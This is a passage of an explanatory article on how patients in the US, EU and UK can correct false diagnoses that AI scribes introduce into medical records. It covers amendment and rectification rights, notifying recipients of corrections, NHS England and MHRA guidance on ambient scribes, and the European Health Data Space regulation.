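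If the hospital agrees, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It does not have to delete the false text. The original is worth keeping because it shows what information earlier clinicians had when they made their decisions. But a model that receives the note without the attachment will read the diabetes as a current diagnosis. Software could solve this by giving models the corrected version and storing the original for legal purposes, but it would also have to find copies of the error in other notes, including reworded ones.

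The hospital can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it and can still act on the request. The second ground makes copies harder to correct, because the man's family doctor could decline to amend the hospital's letter and send him back to the hospital. If the hospital then amends its record and informs the practice, the practice must amend its own.

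If the hospital refuses to correct the record, the man can submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital may write a rebuttal. Whenever the hospital later shares the disputed information, it must include the statement or an accurate summary of it. A doctor can weigh the two sides, but a tool that summarises the record might leave out the disagreement while still including the diagnosis.

### Informing everyone who received the error

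After a hospital accepts an amendment, a specialist may still have the old letter. The US rule requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to inform people the patient names as needing the amendment, and people the hospital knows have the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. The second group includes outside companies that handle patient data for the hospital. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, an explanation of the rule, gives the example of a company that uses the data to make decisions about individuals. The hospital might also have to inform a company that stores records for an AI tool.

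The man may not know which recipients to name. US patients can ask for a list of those who received their information over the past six years, but the list omits disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. His diagnosis would have reached another hospital or his insurer mainly through such disclosures.

European law gives patients more help with this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, an organisation that corrects personal data must notify every recipient unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the patient who the recipients are if the patient asks. CNPD's *Rights of the data subject*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority, lists the right to rectification as Article 16 and the duty to notify as Article 19. But notification works only if the organisation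 knows who has the data. A practice can write to a screening programme that received a false diabetes code, but it may not know which later letters repeated the code.

Patients in Britain can also ask an organisation to restrict the use of disputed data while it considers their challenge. NHS England advises organisations to have a way to mark such data as restricted, so that staff stop using it. If the software also withheld marked entries from AI tools, a false diagnosis could not spread further during the dispute. The US section on amendments contains no similar pause, so the hospital could keep using the man's diagnosis for the full 90 days. A pause can do harm too, for instance if a patient disputes a real allergy and a doctor then can't see it.

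The right to have data erased may not apply to health records. NHS England does not expect organisations to edit a recording in which a clinician states a wrong diagnosis, because the recording accurately captures what the clinician said. Organisations that keep the recording must make clear that the diagnosis is wrong, so that later summaries do not "inadvertently repeat the inaccurate information onto other records". If the error has already reached other records, they should correct those too.

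*Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) should make corrections easier to request in the EU. It creates the European Health Data Space, a common framework for electronic health data. One of its articles, reproduced in Ringholm's *Right of natural persons to rectification*, will let patients request corrections online. The organisation handling a request will check it with a health professional where appropriate. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), the regulation starts to apply in March 2027, and some parts follow between 2029 and 2035.

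### What clinicians, vendors and regulators must do

Clinicians in England must tell patients at the start of a session that they are using an AI scribe, and must respect a refusal. NHS England also considers it good practice to add a line to each letter stating that a scribe helped write it and what type of professional reviewed it.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* recommends that an organisation adopting a scribe appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case and a log of possible hazards, train its staff and regularly audit the notes. The organisation should collect its own data on errors rather than rely on the supplier's. It may have to pay if a patient is harmed, although there is little case law so far. Suppliers must document the safety of their product under the national standard DCB0129, whether or not the product is a medical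 device.

The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in England. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, may look at whether a provider has introduced a tool safely, trained staff to use it and set up a way to report problems.

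Many of these tools are not medical devices under British law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained the criteria in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026). A tool is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes or summarises a conversation, suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud, or drafts a letter from the existing record. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it files notes and orders tests without review. The manufacturer's claims matter too, so a tool that only summarises becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

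Tools that draft discharge summaries from old notes are one of the main ways a copied error spreads, but they can fall outside medical device law. When they do, their manufacturers have no duty under that law to report serious incidents to the MHRA. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, suppliers previously had to register their product as a Class I device to join the NHS registry. The MHRA reasons that these tools do administrative work and that clinicians make the medical decisions. This assumes that clinicians find the errors when they review the drafts.

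The rules may change. In October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA will begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that EU regulators have not settled how device law applies to scribes.

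Smith and Judeh cite US guidance on oversight, testing, monitoring and staff skills from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. They also cite a requirement from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, that the medical record support every service a hospital bills. The man's false diabetes diagnosis could appear to meet this requirement because a doctor signed a note recording it.
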